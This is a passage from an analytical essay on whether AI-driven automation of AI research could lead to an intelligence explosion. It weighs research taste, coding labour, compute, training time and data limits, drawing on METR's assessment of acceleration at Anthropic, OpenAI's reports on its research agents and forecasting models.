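The capability estimate is probably weak evidence about taste. METR has a list of 16 features that make real work messy, such as the lack of a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their own tasks an average score of 7.5 on this list, and they cite an earlier figure of about 3.7 for METR's first set of tasks. Choosing a research direction is messier than the tasks in either set, and it is unclear how many hours it takes or when it is finished. If people have to keep making those choices, the true capability returns could be much lower than 3.45.

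Superhuman taste also fits poorly into this model. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task, and data on the falling cost of reaching a fixed test score wouldn't show the improvement. Tadepalli therefore acknowledges that he leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. He also leaves out experiment compute and the full automation of research. Including superhuman taste would make an explosion more likely and including experiment compute would make it less likely, so 49% is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

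### Fast progress without a taste-only singularity

In February 2026 Kwa built a much simpler alternative with 8 parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It doesn't separate taste from coding. AI automates a growing fraction *f* of all research work but never quite all of it, and people do the rest:

research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^a × C^ζ

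Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and the exponents *a* and ζ (zeta) set how much each contributes. Because no task can substitute for another, the part of the work done by humans determines how fast progress goes.

Even so, in the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research by 2032. By 2035, most simulations have research output between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level. The model assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, so these results don't show that software could do this alone. They suggest that very capable AI could arrive within a decade even if better taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. Kwa regards the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and thinks later progress could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

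He spent about 15 hours on the model and its write-up, and its parameters are educated guesses. Testing it on past data probably isn't feasible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Kwa and Lifland also disagree about how labour and compute combine. Kwa's formula has a σ of 1, so enough compute could make progress infinitely fast, however few people there were. METR reports that Lifland chose a slightly lower σ because he found this implausible. Kwa replied that infinite compute might well produce superintelligence within weeks. The ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period Kwa simulates, so the choice of σ makes little difference there. It matters more for a software-driven explosion, in which labour could grow far more than that while the number of chips stays fixed.

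With fixed chips and staff, progress in Kwa's model always slows eventually. Once AI does nearly all the work, L ÷ (1 − f) grows as S^v, where *v* describes how quickly better AI takes over the remaining tasks. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a×v − β). In Kwa's ranges, a × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the exponent is always negative and the growth rate falls as S rises.

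If taste multiplied research output here as it does in the AI Futures Model, the condition for acceleration would be

a × v + m > β

In the middle of Kwa's ranges, a × v is about 0.07 and β is 0.65, so m would have to exceed 0.58. Lifland's median of 0.25 is well below that. *TasteVal*'s recent rate corresponds to an m of nearly 1 if each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 ECI points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. However, v may already include some of that m, because Kwa sees early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding.

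## What the records of AI companies show

AI companies have used coding agents long enough to have records of the effects. If extra code soon stops helping, their code output should have risen sharply while AI progress barely sped up. If coding labour was the main constraint, progress should have sped up a lot. If research taste is scarce, researchers should be running many more experiments but gaining less from each, because they now test ideas they used to reject. If chips are the limit, the number of experiments should grow only as fast as experiment compute, unless researchers make the experiments smaller.

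Code output per engineer at Anthropic has risen to eight times its 2024 level. Until November 2026, outsiders knew much less about the company's progress.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The data covered benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the study.

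METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and other evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

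The 95% interval leaves out some important uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

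The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

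We can translate these figures roughly into effective compute. A LessWrong commenter who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a recent trend of 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. If AECI points are equivalent to ordinary ECI points, Cunningham and colleagues' conversion implies that effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows nearly 90-fold. The tenfold rate matches the one Davidson and Houlden assumed in 2025. The 90-fold rate is less certain, because models already do so well on many of Anthropic's benchmarks that further gains are hard to measure.

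### How much of this is due to AI?

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when progress began to speed up.

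Hiring may be one of those factors. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring. New staff bring taste as well as labour, so more hiring could speed up progress independently of coding agents.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers another explanation. On the public ECI, the best available models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Almost all of this speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's later speed-up might therefore also have come from large-scale training of reasoning models.

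This explanation would also account for the lower figure that METR got from all developers' models. If it is right, Anthropic's pace will now hold steady, as OpenAI's did after its own speed-up, whereas help from AI should increase with each new model. METR saw evidence on the causes and still gave AI most of the credit for the current pace. That counts against nostalgebraist's explanation, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

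dprkay favours a compromise. The AECI data fit quite well with a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If the new pace began only ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos, the figure is 1.69. The delay is plausible because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and the improvements they make have to go into a later model's training. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. dprkay also acknowledges that the errors are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

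Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the disagreement over AI's share.

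### What people had expected

METR's figure is higher than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. The post called a gain of that size very unlikely.

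Anthropic was also cautious in its August 2026 Risk Report, which stated that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

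Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", so it matters whether the progress speed-up is slightly below or slightly above 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes that the company has already crossed it. Because the threshold applies to progress, researcher uplift has to be considerably larger than 2 before a company reaches it.

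### How much labour does it take to double progress?

Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives one answer. Written with compute included, it is

speed of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is researcher uplift and C is the change in experiment compute. If compute stays the same, research becomes twice as fast when L is 2^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 3.5.

Cotra gets a much higher figure for Anthropic. She starts from METR's finding that the pace of capability progress has roughly doubled. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, and the growth of training compute didn't speed up, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. If software supplied a share x of earlier progress, it must have sped up by a factor of 1 + 1 ÷ x, which is 3 if the share was half and 2.5 if it was two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up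 and AI's share of it.

To estimate the labour required, she then assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour.

The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests the required uplift is now about tenfold, but considers this very uncertain.

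This last adjustment is reasonable under the Jones equation. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. Efficiency is now about 2.3 times what it would have been at the old pace. If β is 0.315, Lifland's median, each further improvement takes 1.3 times as much research effort, which requires 1.7 times as much labour under the square-root rule. The required uplift before the adjustment was 2.5 squared, or 6.25. Multiplying this by 1.7 gives a required uplift of between 10 and 11.

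Greenblatt's 3.5 and Cotra's 10 are answers to different questions, so the gap between them does not by itself show a disagreement about how useful labour is. The table leaves out Cotra's third step and compares the two rules on the same targets.

| What becomes twice as fast | Required software speed-up | Uplift with Greenblatt's exponent | Uplift with Cotra's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
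| Capability progress, if software used to supply two thirds | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Capability progress, if software used to supply half | 3 | 7.4 | 9 |

The two exponents give similar answers in every row. Most of the gap between Greenblatt's figure and Cotra's arises because Greenblatt's is for doubling the speed of research, while Cotra's is for doubling the growth of capability, part of which comes from training compute that AI didn't speed up.

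A tenfold uplift is far more than most people would expect from a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

In October, Anthropic's staff reported an even larger gain, estimating in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions and probably gave the question little thought. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

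### Could faster coding explain the acceleration?

We can also work forwards from researcher uplift to capability progress. In the table, we use Greenblatt's exponent, assume that half of all progress previously came from software, and ignore that ideas are getting harder to find.

| Researcher uplift | Software progress | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate from code output) | 1.7 times faster | 1.3 times faster |
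| 4 (Anthropic's staff in March) | 2.1 times faster | 1.6 times faster |
| 12 (Anthropic's staff in October) | 3.9 times faster | 2.5 times faster |

An eightfold increase in code could therefore speed up capability progress by only about 30%, even if the new code is quite useful. The speedup is much smaller than the increase in code largely because labour is only one input to software, and software is only one source of progress. A modest effect on capability doesn't show that coding has stopped helping researchers.

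The figures limit how far coding could have saturated. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and σ is 0.5, the ceiling on uplift is 4, so coding alone could make capability progress at most about 1.6 times faster. METR's central estimate is that progress became 1.9 times faster. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times faster, which requires an uplift of about 5. Either coding replaces other work better than a σ of 0.5 implies, or it used to take more than half of researchers' time, or AI helps with more than coding.

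With the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models, the required uplift is only about 2.5 if AI again caused 80% of the increase. This equals Kwa's estimate for coding agents and would be compatible with a σ of 0.5 and a ceiling not far above today's uplift. The AECI data count strongly against early saturation only if METR's higher estimate is right. Kwa's figure comes from code written by the second quarter of 2026, and the agents have improved since.

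The interviews suggest that coding labour used to be scarce. One researcher told METR that people had skipped certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. We don't know from this account how many of the additional ideas worked.

### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

A software-driven explosion would require the pace to keep rising. Cotra expects it to, because more capable AI should speed up researchers further. She notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration compounds on the last, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

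Anthropic's average gains over the past year look too small for such a loop to sustain itself without more chips. If AI gave researchers no uplift in October 2025 and a tenfold uplift a year later, after a gain of 29 points, then each point made them about 8% more productive. Research effort would have risen by only about 4% per point, because research also needs compute. The condition from Cunningham and colleagues requires research effort to rise by about 15% per point, or about 7% if software progress is as fast as Anson Ho estimates.

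This comparison shouldn't reassure anyone much, because the latest points may be worth far more than the average and Anthropic isn't limited to a fixed stock of chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details behind that judgement are among the material Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered the bottlenecks that worry sceptics.

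### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do, but less about what they add to progress. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were adding code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

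In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was higher than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that researchers also had more compute, so the agents may account for only part of the increase. The count matters for the dispute over taste and chips, but it would be more useful if OpenAI also published the compute per experiment. That would show whether researchers ran more experiments by making each one smaller, which gets around a shortage of chips, or by using more chips.

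The agents still needed human help on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so it is hard to know how often the agents succeed overall.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that by October the agents could complete without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

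The agents succeed at monitoring runs but fail at three quarters of an important kind of programming, so they are not yet Automated Coders. This doesn't fit neatly with the expectation that agents will master coding first and leave the judgement to people. Some coding labour is still scarce at OpenAI, even though code in general has become easy to produce, so the company's experience can't show what would happen if coding labour were unlimited. Success at monitoring also doesn't imply good research taste, since noticing that a run has failed is much easier than deciding whether it was worth starting.

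The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, but overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit the agents. The share of tasks completed is a poor measure of time saved, because a few failed tasks could hold up an entire project.

Coding agents also use computing power. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. List prices are probably higher than what the computing costs OpenAI. But chips that are running agents can't run experiments at the same time, so a company short of compute has to choose between more coding and more experiments.

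### What the records can tell us about taste

People still supply most of the taste at both companies. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right that AI caused most of the current acceleration, AI can speed up progress substantially before it takes over the major research decisions.

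This is evidence against the view that abundant coding achieves little until AI has excellent taste. It is weaker evidence about how much taste contributed, because METR's figures combine help with code and advice on experiments. A researcher who asks Claude for code may also take its advice on which comparison to run, and AI's scores on tests of experimental taste rose quickly over the same period.

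The AECI may also favour work that needs little taste. It covers tasks with clear answers, and a company can quickly see whether a change to its training improves scores on them. Progress on problems without a clear measure of success may have sped up much less. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader abilities.

To separate taste from coding, we would need both the number of experiments and the software progress at the same company. Suppose researchers run four times as many experiments and software progress doubles. The average experiment then yields half as much. Taste could be the constraint, with the extra experiments testing worse ideas, but good ideas could also have become harder to find, or the experiments could be smaller. A company could check by having experienced researchers rate a random sample of old and new proposals without knowing when they were written.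 If the newer ideas look just as good but bring smaller gains, better taste may not help much.

Outsiders could look for similar patterns in public contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, and they publish the changes that set each record. Better agents should break records more often if coding labour is the constraint, but should produce many more attempts and few additional records if taste is. The contest is an imperfect guide to frontier research because each run takes only minutes, so even an agent with poor taste can try hundreds of ideas. No company could do that with its largest models.

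## Limits that are neither code, taste nor chips

Even with free code, excellent research taste and enough chips for every experiment, a company couldn't improve its AI with a better training method until it had used that method to train a new model, which can take months. It would also need training data, and the best data has so far come from people. Somebody would then have to make hundreds of separate improvements work together in one system.

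### The months it takes to train a model

Eth and Davidson treat training time as one of two major obstacles to an explosion, alongside the fixed supply of chips. The main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, can occupy a large data centre for several months. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, then training time limits how fast AI can improve.

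A company could avoid this by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, using better scaffolding, better prompts or a short round of extra training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis that found one such improvement often helped in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would have. These gains may run out, because the underlying model stays the same.

The company could also shorten its training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could finish the next run in a third of the time and put the remaining tenfold gain into capability. The model would be less capable than if the company had kept the two-month run and put the full thirtyfold gain into capability. Companies already choose how long to train by weighing the cost of computing against the value of finishing early. In an explosion, they would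 choose shorter runs because a model could be out of date before its training ended.

The most speculative way around this limit is a new kind of AI that needs little training, perhaps one that AI researchers design by hand. The company would have to give up the approach behind nearly all recent progress, and nobody knows whether a replacement would work.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow the acceleration of AI progress. It assumes that without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which takes one more doubling, for a total of about six.

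More generally, if the pace of progress is proportional to S^e, where S is software efficiency, retraining changes the exponent from e to e ÷ (1 + e). The new exponent is smaller but still positive, so retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it. If the first doubling takes three months, S reaches infinity in the equation after about 27 months with retraining and 23 without.

This calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Forethought also simulated a company that suddenly automates its research while training still takes a long time. The table shows how many months the simulated AI's capability takes to become infinite when software starts out doubling every two to six weeks.

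| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The true delay may be shorter, because the simulation leaves out better scaffolding and lower running costs, which a company could benefit from immediately. The delay would be much longer if companies couldn't keep all their chips busy on shorter training runs. That could happen because each step of training depends on the step before, which limits how much of the work can be done at once.

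Training can't become instantaneous, however good the methods are. Ord proves that if each trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date. A minimum training time therefore delays progress, but it doesn't cap capability, which can still grow faster than exponentially. For example, suppose a new model takes three months to train and each model's capability, on some scale, is the square of the last one's. A capability of 2 would become 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year.

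Better taste would loosen this limit, because researchers with good taste find the efficiency gains that make shorter runs possible. Coding labour can build scaffolding and prevent crashes, but even a bug-free run has to complete all its arithmetic.

### How much progress came from data

Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that compute doesn't explain. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of this improvement came from better data. Beren sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more, such as larger changes to network design and a new optimiser called Muon. But even the recent success of reinforcement learning was partly due to data. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from, and models had already learned enough from text to succeed sometimes.

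In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better text accounted for about two thirds of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, which supports Beren's argument. If the same is true of the largest models, historical estimates of r partly reflect how much good human writing researchers could find and clean up, and the supply of such writing is finite. A LessWrong post about Beren's argument, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts that companies will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will slow.

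Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, draws a different conclusion from his experiments with Han. The public text collections improved mainly because people got better at filtering text and at having AI write new training text. Machine-learning researchers did this work without being experts in any other field, so an AI able to replace them could presumably continue it.

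### Would data stop an explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the fullest case that a lack of data would only slow an intelligence explosion. Part of the case is that AI wouldn't need millions of examples of every job in the wider economy, because it would first become superhuman at AI research and then invent a way of learning from far fewer. But this assumes that the explosion happens, and the harder question is whether a lack of data would prevent it.

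Training sets have grown by orders of magnitude, and that growth couldn't continue on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so an explosion doesn't need more data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. This is a good answer on the quantity of data, but quality matters more if better data produced most of the past efficiency gains.

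Companies have improved their training data by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best material that companies can easily get from people. Filtering can bring a training set up to this level but not beyond it, so the history of filtering that Patel relies on is weak evidence of what happens above it.

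To surpass human experts, AI has to create examples better than any people have made. It could think about each one for a long time, which uses scarce compute, or practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects both to work, but more slowly than copying experts.

The next premise is that the handicap slows every stage by the same proportion. Suppose an explosion would take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data makes every step take 50% longer, the two stages take six months and one and a half months, and progress still accelerates.

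The argument depends mostly on this premise. In the Jones equation, a constant handicap lowers *a* and leaves r unchanged. But if good data becomes harder to create as AI moves further beyond human ability, β rises and r falls, possibly below 1. Forethought's evidence against a large effect is indirect. Data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, and progress there may not have slowed.

Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax", which affects taste directly. The first AI to match human researchers will have learned today's methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If it then invents something as important as the Transformer, no such material will exist for the new method. A few AI-written papers won't be enough to learn it from, because language models now learn from at least 100,000 times as many words as a person takes in over a lifetime. An AI that matches people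 at using today's methods could therefore fall behind them at using the ones it invents.

The company could make up for this handicap by having AI write many varied examples, or by making AI learn from fewer of them. Forethought argues that every new method would bring roughly the same handicap, so progress would again be slower but still accelerate. A reader commented that this may underestimate the problem. If keeping good taste while methods change requires learning from few examples, an explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. *TasteVal* can't settle this, because none of the final submissions that its creators checked used a component new to the literature.

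Forethought would be surprised if the need for data made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, but it is less confident about the period before the explosion. AI has plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research taste, so companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Abundant coding labour would help build those tasks and the programs that grade them. Better taste would help in choosing which tasks to build, but a shortage of data could keep AI's taste poor.

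### Lambert's frictions

Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to building its successors but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. A runaway loop requires models that can keep improving themselves, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three.

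Growing complexity is one source of friction. Lambert borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is the claim that ideas get harder to find, which the Jones equation already includes as β, so it is a reason to expect a low r rather than an additional limit.

Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers building leading models make many ideas work together. He attributes over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training to gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. Better taste would ease this problem, but more coding labour could aggravate it by producing more changes to combine.

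Coordination is a separate problem. Lambert expects companies that add agents and compute to get more repetition. Salvaggio (2026) suggests in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this is because the agents are copies of one model with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. In the Jones equation, duplicated work lowers λ. If r is 1.2 for human teams and λ is a third lower for teams of identical agents, r falls to 0.8 and the explosion dies out. Extra coding agents wouldn't help, but better taste might if it led agents to try different ideas.

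Lambert argues that more compute reliably lowers a model's error, but that nobody knows whether the better model will be worth more to users.

The best reply to Lambert is that narrow improvements in AI research often turn out to be general. Patel points out that researchers developed the Transformer for translation and later used it for images. They first made reasoning models work for school mathematics and simple programs, then applied them much more widely. An AI that only improves a few well-chosen measures could therefore produce a better all-round researcher. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining those measures is most of the work. Models' taste multipliers fell when *TasteVal* hid the score, which gives her some support.

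None of these frictions sets a maximum speed. They would stop progress from accelerating only if the losses they cause grew faster than AI's ability to deal with them, and the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace suggests that this hasn't happened so far. Lambert holds his view tentatively, and in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026) he stresses how uncertain he and Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, are about where AI is heading.

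### Naam's weak loop

The writer Ramez Naam expects very rapid but not runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates from the model by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Anthropic's average gains over the past year imply a factor of only about four, or about two if software progress is as fast as Anson Ho estimates.

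Naam argues that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports a similar argument from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. But diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, since every model of one already includes them. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is therefore better evidence for his view than the rising cost of progress. But that estimate describes a loop that still includes people, and it could change a good deal once AI replaces them.

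Some of Naam's evidence concerns human supervision. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares company data with extrapolations of METR's time horizon. OpenAI's models needed help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models could do in the company's own work, and 41 times as long for Google's models.

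If that ratio stayed constant, real research would lag the benchmarks by about five doublings of the time horizon, which is only a delay, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. By Amdahl's law, research that needs people also has a speed limit for as long as it needs them. More code would only give people more to check, but AI with good enough judgement to check its own work would remove the limit. The best reply to Naam here is that the need for help is shrinking, since the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone doubled between March and October.

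His most striking figure is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This is mainly about compute. Experiments need chips as well as agents, so a chip shortage could produce this result even if the agents worked together perfectly. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether they got better.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), a post about coordination, Naam argues that more agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones, and that this benefit may stop growing altogether. An introduction to the post mentions an apparent counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Many people credit that solution to a large swarm of agents. But mathematicians can check a proof without training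 a model, so swarms may help less with AI research. If Naam is right, extra coding agents wouldn't remove this limit, but more capable ones could. Speed alone would still help a company with many ordinary problems to solve.

Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, but newer evidence goes against him. Some of it comes from METR's findings at Anthropic and some from OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) measured how well 13 OpenAI models released since 2022 predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining and before any further training. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs or more relevant data could have caused some of the speed-up, so the result doesn't show that AI's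 help with research did. But it's now hard to argue that training time, data or complexity has already begun to slow OpenAI down.
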